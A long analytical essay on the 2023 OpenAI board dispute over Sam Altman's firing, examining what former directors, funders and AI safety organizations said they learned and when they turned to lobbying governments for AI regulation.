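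Murati said under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board, according to Futurism. Sutskever had made a similar accusation in his memo, based on what Murati told him, without asking the lawyer concerned.

Altman said there had been misunderstandings, and testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board." The court's ruling for OpenAI in May 2026 did not settle whether he had tried to, because Musk had sued over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins, and the board's reasons for firing Altman were only part of the background. There is good evidence that the directors often lacked information they needed, since several people who worked closely with Altman described similar behaviour. The evidence that he meant to deceive them is weaker, and Toner and Tasha McCauley have not published documents that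 would prove it.

### Whether any board could have resisted

Lostri and colleagues concluded that profit pressure will overcome any internal check. They argued that AI companies cannot credibly commit to moving slowly, because commercial pressure comes from both inside the company and the market. They compared AI with cybersecurity, where the US government relied for decades on voluntary standards while companies had little financial reason to delay insecure products. If they are right, better directors could only delay this failure, and the remedy is regulation. They left open what the rules should be and whether society should want them.

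Their argument can still hold despite WilmerHale's finding about the cause of the dismissal, since money may have decided how the dispute ended even if it did not start it. But the finding makes the episode a weaker example of a company choosing profit over safety, because Altman's supporters could honestly say that nobody had shown them a safety problem.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School also doubted that unusual corporate structures could restrain the profit motive. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) follows him in arguing that safety teams will be swept away unless the company's basic structure includes a counterweight to the chief executive. OpenAI's nonprofit board was such a counterweight on paper, so its defeat supports Tallarita's doubts about structures like OpenAI's, though it does not rule out that a better structure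 could work.

Competition is a further reason to regulate, and would have been even if the board's decision had held. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* that a cautious OpenAI or Anthropic does little good if Google or Microsoft keeps developing AI at full speed.

Others blamed how the directors used their power. Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites, thought the directors meant well but owed staff and other stakeholders a clear and convincing explanation. On this view, a safety-minded funder should still want board seats and fill them with people who know how to replace a chief executive. These directors would hire independent lawyers early, check the evidence, get key executives to commit in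 writing, and have a successor ready who was willing to defend the decision.

Better preparation would surely have helped the directors, especially with Murati, and their mistakes explain why they lost so quickly. But they might have lost even if they had prepared well. A careful board would have faced the same offer from Microsoft and the same employees with shares to sell, and a longer inquiry would have given Altman more time to find out about it.

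### Boards with more support and more accountability

The structure may also have left the directors too isolated. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, examined the safety bodies that OpenAI had in 2024. The chief executive appointed the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to tell the company's leaders and the board about dangers that a separate testing team found. The group could recommend precautions, but the leaders chose what to do, subject to a veto by the board. The board relied on both groups for information, so its oversight of the chief executive depended on people he controlled. Caputo recommended protections like those of the US Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and are hard to remove. Under this proposal, the board would approve appointments to the safety group, whose members would report directly to the board and be protected from dismissal, and the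 company would set aside money for their work.

A board with staff like these would not have had to rely on a disappearing email from one worried scientist. But it would still have needed Microsoft's computers, and Caputo thought some outside regulation would remain necessary.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein worried more about who could correct the directors, since a nonprofit board like OpenAI's has no shareholders and chooses its own successors. In 2023, employees and Microsoft corrected the directors, although neither had a duty to protect the public.

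Yet insulated boards can work. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point to companies owned by foundations, which are common in Denmark. Most studies find that these companies do about as well financially as ordinary ones, often with somewhat less risk, though there is less evidence about their social effects. Probably few of them have needed nearly as much capital as OpenAI, so the comparison is only mildly encouraging.

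McDonnell and Rozenshtein wanted governments to strengthen company governance alongside ordinary regulation. Regulators could inspect companies with approved governance structures less often, favor them for public contracts, or appoint one or a few of their directors. They also suggested letting AI safety organizations choose some directors, which would give those organizations a more secure place on company boards than they ever had at OpenAI. Their main worry was that an impressive structure might falsely reassure regulators, who would then do too little.

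Rozenshtein had also co-written the 2023 article with Lostri, which called meaningful self-regulation through clever corporate forms "a chimera". Less than a year later, he and McDonnell wrote that a structure like OpenAI's "could still have merit", perhaps after more experiments to fix its weaknesses.

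## What directors, funders and advocates said they learned

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley have said most clearly that the OpenAI dispute was a reason to turn to governments. But people often remember a change of mind as neater than it was, so it helps to check what each speaker wanted before November 2023.

### Toner and McCauley's article

On 26 May 2024, six months after leaving OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that they had joined "cautiously optimistic" that the company's way of governing itself could be a model for other AI companies. They had since concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", and they wanted governments to start building regulatory frameworks immediately. Business Insider reported that they also stood by their decision to remove Altman.

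They wrote that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI. Since it failed, they argued, nobody should expect more from companies with weaker protections. This argument is persuasive only if OpenAI really was the best case. Someone could accept their account of OpenAI and still think that a company with better-informed directors and less dependence on one investor might do better.

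The directors' reasons for firing Altman also differ from the lessons they say they learned. In video testimony from May 2026, Toner again attributed the dismissal to concerns about his honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). The obvious remedy for dishonesty in a chief executive is to appoint someone honest, which requires no new law.

The former directors' lesson is more about why the board lost than why it acted. Perrigo (2024), in *Helen Toner*, a profile for TIME, quotes their article, in which they wrote that self-regulation without outside oversight "will end up unenforceable", even with the best intentions. Directors may judge a chief executive correctly and still be unable to enforce their decision.

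### Toner's proposals to the Senate

In September 2024 a subcommittee of the US Senate held a hearing on what AI insiders thought of government oversight. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists Toner as a witness alongside former technical staff from Google and OpenAI. It was here that Toner said her time on the board had taught her how fragile internal guardrails are "when money is on the line". She made six main proposals:

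- Developers of high-stakes AI would have to disclose information about their training data, safety tests, risk management and real-world incidents, and about how they use new systems inside the company.
- Government agencies would pay for safety research and for better ways to measure what AI can do and how dangerous it is.
- The law would require independent audits of some AI systems, and a federal authority could license the auditors.
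- Employees of AI companies would get clear legal channels for raising safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover.
- The government would hire technical experts faster and give agencies enough money to do their technical work.
- Lawmakers would clarify who is liable when AI causes harm, so that developers and the businesses using their systems have a reason to take care.

Toner also wanted Congress to prepare stronger oversight that it could bring in later, perhaps quickly.

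Several of these proposals address the problem Toner had complained about at OpenAI. Disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection would give outsiders information that does not have to pass through the chief executive. They would do less about the board's other weakness, its inability to enforce its decisions. An auditor can report that a company skipped a safety test, but somebody else must have the power to stop the release. That power would presumably come from the stronger oversight she wanted Congress to develop.

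Most of Toner's arguments to the senators had nothing to do with the board, and a policy researcher who had never been a director could have made nearly all of them. She said that researchers had no agreed way to measure AI's progress or its risks, and that current safety methods were "bandaids". She added that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done.

Toner began her policy work years before she joined the board and continued it while she served. Shortly after the dispute, Wade and Bach noted that she had called on the US government to act only a month earlier. She therefore already thought governments should step in, though the dispute may well have made her more certain. By her own account, it ended her hope that a company like OpenAI could govern itself.

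The dispute also gave Toner a bigger audience. She told Perrigo that more senior officials had asked for her views in 2024 than in any earlier year, and that she had noticed "a bit more skepticism" about leaving companies to govern themselves, but also more industry lobbying against regulation. The dispute could therefore have helped the cause of regulation by getting more people to listen to its advocates, even if none of them changed strategy. Toner didn't endorse a particular bill, and hoped that governments would try different approaches and keep what worked.

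Toner's recommendations hardly changed over the next two years, but the board dispute became less prominent in her arguments for them. In a 2024 TED talk, she called for outside auditors so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop. In Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (September 2025), she recommended transparency as a policy that many people in a divided field could support, and suggested that Congress start by questioning executives in public.

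In April, Toner (2026) described disclosure in more detail in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Some information could go to the public. Test results on cyberattacks or biological weapons might go only to the government, and an independent auditor could check commercially sensitive material at the company's offices under a confidentiality agreement. She wanted companies to explain why they considered their precautions sufficient and to report how far AI was automating their own research. Her stated reason was that private companies were building a technology of great strategic importance while Congress could see very little of it. She mentioned OpenAI's board only as part of her biography, and her case for disclosure evidently did not depend on Altman, though she had little reason to bring him up at a hearing about Chinese theft of American technology.

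### Other former directors

McCauley is more likely to have changed her mind because of the dispute. She is not known to have campaigned for regulation before 2023, although she had advised the Centre for the Governance of AI. The evidence is limited, however. Apart from the article with Toner, her main public statement is her deposition, which concerned events at OpenAI, and she does not seem to have published any policy proposals of her own.

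Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, left OpenAI's board in June 2023 to run for president, before the board conflict later that year. In early 2024 he wrote in *Politico Magazine* that, after two decades in national security, he was "freaked out" by a briefing on GPT-4 he received as a director, The Hill reported. Hurd wanted developers of powerful AI to apply to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, for a permit before releasing it, according to Sumability's *Hurd Calls for Guardrails on AI Development Amid OpenAI Turmoil*.

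A permit would be a much stronger control than anything on Toner's list, because an agency could refuse to grant one. Hurd called the events of November 2023 troubling, but he seems to have worried mainly about the technology. He recalled that the great majority of the board's conversations during his time as a director had been about safety and alignment. He evidently wanted the state to license AI without thinking that his own board had neglected its job.

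Ilya Sutskever, who has mostly spoken of procedural mistakes, told the court in May 2026 that "The mission of OpenAI is larger than the structure", Wang reported. This suggests he did not think the mission depended on any particular board, but it is not an argument for regulation.

### Tallinn before and after the dispute

Jaan Tallinn gave up on his strategy well before OpenAI's board acted. In an interview that Semafor published on 28 April 2023, he said "Plan A failed", meaning his attempt to steer AI companies by investing in them. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had arranged an open letter calling for a six-month pause in research, and he was disappointed that Anthropic and the other AI companies he had funded had not signed it. He complained of a mismatch between worrying in private and publicly resisting any step that would help.

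Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more careful than its competitors. But he was not sure that anyone should be building models like theirs, and he believed that even conscientious companies could no longer keep AI under control. He now thought the best thing governments could do was cap the computing power that developers may use to train a new model, a limit that would apply to a company regardless of who sat on its board.

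In November 2023 he told a journalist that the crisis at OpenAI had shown that voluntary governance by people motivated by effective altruism was fragile. "So the world should not rely on such governance working as intended," he said. He described himself as confused about how the crisis would affect the danger from AI, and pointed to a prediction market where bettors expected it to make matters worse.

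By the April interview, before the board dispute, Tallinn had already lost faith in his plan and asked for government limits because companies would not support a pause. Someone who read only the November statement would probably think the dispute had turned him against company governance. He would presumably still have wanted the cap if the board had won.

The dispute may have broadened his pessimism, however. In April he complained that companies run by worried people would not take the steps he wanted. By November he had also seen directors take a drastic step that did not last. That is another reason to distrust voluntary arrangements, but he had already made his main recommendation.

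### Karnofsky and the funders

Holden Karnofsky, who held Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI until 2021, has also become more doubtful about unusual company structures. In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, the host mentioned OpenAI and the trust that chooses some of Anthropic's directors, and asked whether he was disillusioned with such structures. Karnofsky said he was "less positive on it than I was". Five years earlier he had liked them partly because little else in AI safety seemed solid, and because a company would find them hard to undo. He now saw them as a big risk because they can go wrong in unexpected ways and cause a backlash. He did not consider them useless, and called Anthropic's trust an ongoing experiment.

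Karnofsky did not name the November 2023 dispute, though his answer could be read as a comment on it. Another reason for him to care less about structures was that people worried about AI now had many more practical projects to work on.

Karnofsky also did not recommend that safety advocates simply move from boards to governments. He thought that the risk could not become low without government policy, because a company can be very cautious only when its competitors have to follow the same rules. He hoped that campaigners for strict international regulation would succeed, although he thought some of them were ineffective. But in his own work at Anthropic, he wanted to develop cheap precautions that regulators might later require. If ten talented people who cared about safety wanted to work at an AI company, he would send eight or nine of them to the most responsible one they could find. He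 also thought Anthropic had been right not to campaign for licensing, which Hurd wanted, because the company would have lost credibility without getting the law passed.

Karnofsky's career fits neither side of the popular account very well, because he went from trying to influence a company as a director to trying to do so as an employee. His financial interests are a reason for caution. The interviewer put his family's stake in Anthropic at tens of millions of dollars, possibly more. Karnofsky agreed that listeners should consider this and said they should not simply trust him.

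Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, does not appear to have published any lesson from the dispute. Some of what the funders learned may also be confidential. In an online discussion of the OpenAI grant, one commenter recalled a researcher at Open Philanthropy saying that the board seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. This account is second-hand and impossible to check, but it could plausibly explain why the public record contains only the seat's failures.

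### Advocates who already wanted laws

Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who worked on technology policy at Stanford, said the dispute would not have changed her plans. When GZERO Media asked in a November 2023 interview, *Like asking the butcher how to test his meat*, how she would respond if she were still in Parliament, she said she would work on regulation "before, during, and after this drama".

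Schaake hoped that OpenAI's failure would persuade others of the need for "democratic governance, not corporate governance", with public research and independent oversight to decide which risks are acceptable. Although she was a committed supporter of regulation, she was sorry that the failure might discredit the whole idea of giving investors less power.

Others used the dispute to support arguments they were already making. Brando Benifei, one of two members of the European Parliament leading negotiations over the EU's AI Act, said in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (2023) that the events showed society could not rely on "visionary CEOs" and needed regulation. That same week, France, Germany and Italy had come out in favour of self-regulation through codes of conduct for the makers of general-purpose models such as GPT-4, so the dispute gave Benifei a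 timely example of self-regulation going wrong.

Nicolas Moës of the Future Society, a think tank in Brussels, said in the same article that "Governments are the only ones who can say no to investors". Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, concluded that companies could not make themselves ethical by combining nonprofit and for-profit bodies, and that governments had to act. Both treated the dispute as an argument for regulation, but they were answering a reporter's questions within days of it. Their remarks are better evidence of what they found persuasive than of any change in what they did.

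Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, drew a narrower lesson. Altman had told Bloomberg in June 2023 that it was important that the board could fire him. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," Ord said. He thought that if the board had been powerless all along, it was probably good that people had found out. That seems right, because a safeguard that does not work can do harm by reassuring people. Ord did not recommend a law, and he worried that AI had become a race between some of the world's biggest companies, a problem that neither boards nor charters could fix.

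### Advocates of better boards

Some people took the dispute as a reason to improve company governance. David Shrier of Imperial College Business School, who had sat on the boards of several technology companies, called it "a colossal failure of governance" and blamed the speed of OpenAI's growth, saying ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in six weeks. He wanted companies with so much influence to have governance mature enough to match it. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's publication, pointed to startups where the same people are founders, directors and executives. Half of OpenAI's directors worked for the company they were supposed to oversee, so by this reasoning the remedy would be to separate the jobs.

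IAI's *We need to democratize AI* starts from the premise that holding powerful companies accountable is too important to leave to directors those companies appoint, which Toner and McCauley might accept. But it concludes that a new form of company governance, with a better claim to represent humanity, is more promising than the "sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation". A board with more public legitimacy might have found more defenders in November 2023.

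At least one person in the AI safety community thought the mistake had been to value board seats too little. In another online discussion of Open Philanthropy's grant, this commenter argued that the deal lost its value when the community lost its place on OpenAI's board. The seat had probably been one of the community's most important assets, the commenter wrote, and nobody seemed to have put up a real fight for it. Someone who holds this view would respond by seeking more board seats and defending them harder.

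## When and why safety organizations turned to government

Most of the safety organizations that now lobby governments had started, or were at least hiring, before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. The dismissal cannot explain those earlier decisions, although it may have affected how fast the groups grew and how seriously officials took them.

### Policy work before ChatGPT

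Some people who worried about AI had been advising governments for years. In 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with Open Philanthropy as its main early funder. Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board at the time, so the organization was trying to influence a company and a government at once. Helen Toner did the same from 2021, when she joined OpenAI's board while working at the center.

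In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A 1970 US law allows nonprofits to do this. Many of the fellows had come through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in government. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators for AI legislation, and that each of them had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who was planning to require AI developers to get licences, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

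Many of Politico's sources called this a conflict of interest. Critics also feared that the fellows would steer Congress toward distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrain technology companies sooner. The fellowships must have taken much planning, because people have to apply and find a placement before they can advise a senator. They also somewhat resembled a board seat, since the funder placed people it trusted close to decision-makers. Fellows have no vote, but Open Philanthropy could pay for many of them, while it had only ever had one seat at OpenAI.

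### Lawmakers become interested

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI soon became one of the most popular subjects in Congress. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signatories asked companies to pause voluntarily and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. None of the leading companies paused.

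In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. The statement proposed no law, but the signatures made it much harder for politicians to dismiss the worry as science fiction.

By September, Blumenthal and his Republican colleague Josh Hawley had held three hearings on AI in five months. The Center for AI Safety's *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* describes the plan they produced, which would have required a licence from an independent body for general-purpose AI and for AI in high-risk uses. The Campaign for AI Safety, a small advocacy group, cited this plan, a new bill in California and a panel of experts appointed by the British government as signs of "a profound shift in AI policy in just six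 months". But Congress had not yet voted on any of the main AI bills, and Hawley complained that nothing was advancing.

New policy groups were opening in Washington at about the same time. Four weeks before the dismissal, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several, most with links to effective altruism. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which the entrepreneur Daniel Colson launched in August, had met two dozen lawmakers and planned to start lobbying. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had been publishing research since late September. The Center for AI Safety had just registered its first federal lobbyist.

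On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order directing federal agencies to study and manage a wide range of AI risks. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and launched the first national AI safety institute. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Annual Report 2023* called that year the most consequential so far for AI governance.

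People with ties to the AI safety community could claim some credit for this. Jason Matheny, the first director of the Georgetown centre, was by then running the RAND Corporation, a large research organization. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed the coming order. He may have exaggerated to his own staff, but by mid-November advocates clearly had something to show for their work with governments, and they had no comparable public success from OpenAI's board.

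### Dates and reasons

The table compares seven organizations. Several of them had no earlier work to move away from, because they began as advocacy groups.

| Organization | Earlier work | Later work | Date of change | Reason given | Did it cite the OpenAI dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Technical alignment research | Policy and public communication, with some research | 2023, announced January 2024 | Alignment research was too slow, and the public and policymakers had become more receptive | No |
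| Center for AI Safety | Research and public statements | Lobbying, through a separate Action Fund | July 2023 | To promote laws that reduce large-scale risks from AI | No, it began earlier |
| Center for AI Policy | None | Lobbying Congress for binding safety laws | June 2023 | Congress alone could override AI companies in a lasting way | No, it began earlier |
| ControlAI | None | Campaigns for binding limits on AI | October 2023 | Companies' own safety policies would let them keep building stronger models | No, it began earlier |
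| Americans for Responsible Innovation | None | Advocacy in Washington and later in the states | Hiring by October 2023, launched March 2024 | Policymakers needed a framework for fast-moving technology | No |
| Encode | Campaigning against biased algorithms in the justice system | Campaigning for laws on frontier AI | Gradual, by 2024 | To try many approaches in an uncertain situation | Unclear |
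| Secure AI Project | None | Promoting state AI safety laws | Active by 2025 | To reduce the risk of severe harm through practical policies | Unclear |

Americans for Responsible Innovation was already advertising a job in October 2023, before the dispute, when Matsakis found the advertisement. One of its founders, the entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend, told her that he was paying for everything himself. The group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* dates its founding to "late 2023", which could be misread as the weeks after the dispute.

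### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI has changed direction several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring better morals. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the institute had turned to alignment. It later spent several years building a community of people interested in extinction risks, then focused on mathematical theory from 2013 and on research involving more engineering from 2017. By December 2020, its leaders thought the engineering work had largely failed.

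MIRI says it cut back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and began moving into communications and governance in 2023. So the institute had been looking for a new plan for about three years when the OpenAI board acted.

Malo Bourgon, who had become chief executive in October 2023, explained the new plan in MIRI's January 2024 update. MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments were not ready for that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or stop the whole field later. MIRI's communications work was mainly meant to support these aims.

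Until recently, MIRI had considered such an agreement so difficult that it put more hope in a technical solution. It grew more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its researchers had expected. The response to its own publicity also gave it some hope for an agreement. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in TIME, and his article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week. Harlan Stewart, of MIRI's communications team, says the article also led to worried questions at a White House press briefing.

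Bourgon's update mentions OpenAI as one of the companies whose chief executives signed the extinction statement, but it does not mention OpenAI's board. He must have finished the update after the board dispute, because he describes attending a Senate forum on AI risk that Stewart dates to December 2023. He also seems unlikely to have left the dispute out to be polite, since MIRI was publicly telling AI companies to stop their most important work.

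Not everyone at MIRI agreed. In a footnote, one colleague argued that research was still what the institute did best in the medium to long term. Even weeks after OpenAI's directors lost, this person expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies, and from building a scientific consensus about the risks, than from regulation over the next one to three years. They wanted to reach companies with technical evidence and did not suggest seeking board seats.

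The new strategy changed MIRI's work more than its size. In April 2024 its new technical governance team had two members and hoped to have five to eight by the end of the year. The team would examine companies' safety policies, answer government consultations and advise policymakers. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024, near the low end of its annual spending over the previous five years. At the end of 2024 it did not know how many past donors to its alignment research would also fund policy work.

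### The Center for AI Policy and the case for Congress

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023 and announced it in August. Private donors and a small grant programme provided its initial money. In its launch notice, the group said it wanted the US government to have a "stop button for AI". It had drafted a law for a federal authority that would license advanced systems, monitor the hardware used to build them, and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. In October its director, Thomas Larsen (2023), took the group's concerns to a federal advisory committee on AI.

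Jason Green-Lowe, who later took over as director, explained in spring 2025 why the group concentrated on Congress. He wanted an institution that could overrule companies worth billions of dollars and whose decisions would last. Voluntary standards were not strong enough, because a single company that refused to sign or broke its word could still build a dangerous system. His example was OpenAI's promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research, which he said the company had broken without any financial penalty. The board dispute also took place at OpenAI, but his example does not depend on it.

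Green-Lowe thought state laws were better, but the federal government could override them or put pressure on state politicians. He also doubted that states could stand up to the companies. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the civil division of California's justice department cost $20 million. Executive orders were too easy to cancel, and Trump had already revoked Biden's October 2023 order on AI. Congress can overrule both companies and states, and it very rarely repeals its own laws.

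The weakness in this argument is that Congress also very rarely passes AI safety laws. Green-Lowe accepted that it might do nothing for years. He argued that advocates should prepare a plan and make friends in Congress, so that lawmakers would know what to do after a disaster or once enough voters demanded action. He thought safety advocates had already missed one such chance in spring 2023, when members of Congress were alarmed but the movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network to promote it.

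Some funders were nervous about this kind of lobbying, partly because a law that is hard to repeal is also hard to correct. Green-Lowe found that congressional staff reacted to talk of a ban with "blank stares", so he asked instead for compulsory audits and a small government office that could block a release if the audit was inadequate. In April 2025 his group rewrote its model law to rely more on private auditors and less on officials, hoping to attract Republicans.

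By then it had held 406 meetings in Congress, with an average of about six full-time staff. Three offices had accepted its changes to their draft bills, but Congress passed none of those bills. Green-Lowe warned that the group would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money. It did not find enough and closed in 2025.

A former employee later blamed both the group and its funders. The group had hired too quickly and given people jobs that did not suit them, and two founding members left early, partly because they disagreed about its direction. Funders also held advocacy to a higher standard than research, because a bad campaign could make AI safety a partisan issue. Someone who worked in government relations suspected that reporting like Politico's had made prominent donors wary of funding federal policy work.

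The closure is some evidence that only part of the field rushed to lobby governments after the dispute. Eighteen months after Altman's return, one of the few groups openly asking Congress for binding safety rules could not pay its staff. The group estimated that AI governance had about three researchers for every advocate, and the former employee thought the number was closer to five. Much of the turn to government has evidently been policy research. The closure may partly reflect the group's own problems, though, and some of its competitors were growing.

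### Groups that grew after the dispute

US tax law makes it fairly easy to see when a charity becomes serious about lobbying. Ordinary charities can do only a limited amount. Organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code can lobby without limit, but their donors cannot deduct their gifts. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a database entry drawn from tax filings, shows that the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm began in July 2023, two months after the extinction statement. It had two employees and spent about $139,000 that year. Its early filing described a goal of reducing "societal-scale risks", but the fund now talks about preserving American leadership in AI and protecting national security, probably because that is what politicians want to hear.

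Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation with Brad Carson, a former congressman. On 6 March 2024, Carson and Gastfriend (2024) wrote in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* that they founded the group to protect the public from dangerous uses of AI without holding back innovation, and promised to take no money from the industry. They did not mention OpenAI. According to Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), the group wanted to adapt rules from finance, cybersecurity and nuclear energy to rebut Silicon Valley's claim that Washington did not know how to regulate AI.

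In September 2026 the group started a programme to advocate for AI policy in all 50 states, with a dozen new staff. Giovanni Rocco, who announced it, cited the growing number of state legislatures considering AI laws and a wave of industry-backed proposals. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) quotes Carson as saying that the states could no longer be "a secondary front". Green-Lowe had advised against working in the states because Washington might overrule them, but at least this part of the movement seems to have turned away from his advice because of experience.

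ControlAI began in Britain in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. It opposed responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add precautions as their models become more capable. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argued that these policies would in practice let companies make their models stronger without limit. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that 60 percent of people in a British poll for ControlAI supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. Weeks after ControlAI began, the actions of OpenAI's board gave people another reason to distrust companies' promises to regulate themselves.

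ControlAI says that it kept an endorsement of scaling policies out of the summit's final statement. That claim is hard to check because the governments involved had plenty of their own reasons to leave it out. ControlAI's later choices do not look like a reaction to the OpenAI dispute. It campaigned against deepfakes from December 2023 to June 2024, and started its main effort to win over members of the UK Parliament only in December 2024. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* counts that effort among the fastest such campaigns in recent British politics, although its two authors belong to a community that works with ControlAI.

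Encode changed the subject of its campaigns over time, but it had been trying to influence the law since its first one. Sneha Revanur, then 15, launched it as Encode Justice in July 2020 to oppose a California ballot measure that would have expanded the use of biased algorithms in the state's justice system. In 2026 Zershaaneh Qureshi interviewed her about how Encode had grown into a coalition that included conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors and AI safety researchers, and had helped to win California's frontier AI law. Revanur tried many things at once because nobody could know in advance which would work.

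The Secure AI Project is the only organization in the table with no sign of activity before the dispute. Its chief executive, Nick Beckstead, joined Open Philanthropy in 2014 and was there when it got its board seat at OpenAI. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* notes that the project's policy director also came from Open Philanthropy. Their time there is weak evidence that they trusted in board seats and then gave up on them, because people who work for a funder may not believe in every grant it makes. Beckstead had also worked on policy at the Center for AI Safety before he ran the project.

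### Why they moved in 2023

Three other causes could explain the turn to government: ChatGPT, faster technical progress, and politicians' sudden willingness to listen. They are hard to separate because ChatGPT was an example of fast progress and did much to interest politicians. MIRI's history helps a little to separate them, because its leaders had been pessimistic about alignment since at least 2020 but turned to policy only in 2023, when they found an audience. Politicians' willingness to listen best explains why MIRI chose policy, while slow alignment research explains why it was ready to leave its old strategy.

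The other groups also timed their moves to what governments were doing, since an organization that wants to change a law has to follow lawmakers' schedules, regardless of events at OpenAI. The Center for AI Policy wanted to use what it called the current policy window. ControlAI formed in time for a summit, and Carson's group expanded into the states as their legislatures took up AI.

Relying too much on the reasons that organizations publish could still be a mistake. Carson and Gastfriend's silence about OpenAI proves little, because a new group that needs meetings with both parties has little to gain from reminding people of a failed attempt to remove a popular chief executive, especially when the directors had links to effective altruism. MIRI's omission is more informative because it said many other unpopular things in the same document.

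Almost none of these organizations had ever tried to influence a company through its board, so groups that had relied on board seats can barely be compared with groups that never had. MIRI came from research, Encode came from campaigning, and several others did not yet exist. The clearest exceptions are Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, and both had turned to government before the OpenAI board's defeat in November 2023. Tallinn had called for government limits by April 2023, and Open Philanthropy was supporting policy work while Karnofsky was still on OpenAI's board.

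The dispute more likely affected what came later. It might have helped new groups recruit staff or persuade donors, and their founding dates don't rule that out. But these groups also had new bills to fight over and wealthy opponents to answer. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group's organizers attributed a surge in donations to a backlash against pro-AI political spending. The group had also received $20 million from Anthropic, so at least one AI company was helping to fund the campaign to regulate its industry.

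### Did the dispute damage safety advocates?

Many people expected the dispute to make life harder for anyone who talked about AI safety. Two days after the agreement on Altman's return, Wade and Bach called AI safety the clear loser and predicted that people with serious concerns would struggle to be heard in Silicon Valley. Gizmodo's *After OpenAI’s Blowup* asked why anyone should trust people to oversee a superintelligence when they could not foresee the consequences of firing their boss. It also reported that the dispute had further radicalized "effective accelerationists", who oppose regulation and want technology to advance as fast as possible.

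These opinions were from the same week, and later events in Washington did not support them very well. In December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people Schumer and his colleagues invited to their forum on AI risk. Schumer opened it by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. Toner also found that more senior officials wanted her advice in 2024 than before. The invitations show that the dispute had not made safety advocates unwelcome, though not that senators agreed with them.

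Advocates also had reputation problems unrelated to Altman. Police had arrested Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and one of effective altruism's biggest backers, in December 2022, and Colson had since tried to distance himself from the movement. Politico's articles came out a month before the dispute. Green-Lowe recalled that journalists used to portray AI safety as a naive or corrupt project of billionaires, and he thought coverage had improved by 2025. He may have been too optimistic about the change, since he gave his own group some of the credit for it.

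Safety advocates could have lost respect in Silicon Valley but kept it in Washington, which would have made government more attractive by comparison, even to people who drew no lesson about boards from the dispute. At the time, though, Wade and Bach thought that regulation was urgent but its prospects were poor, because Britain had ruled out new AI laws in the short term and the EU's AI Act was in trouble.

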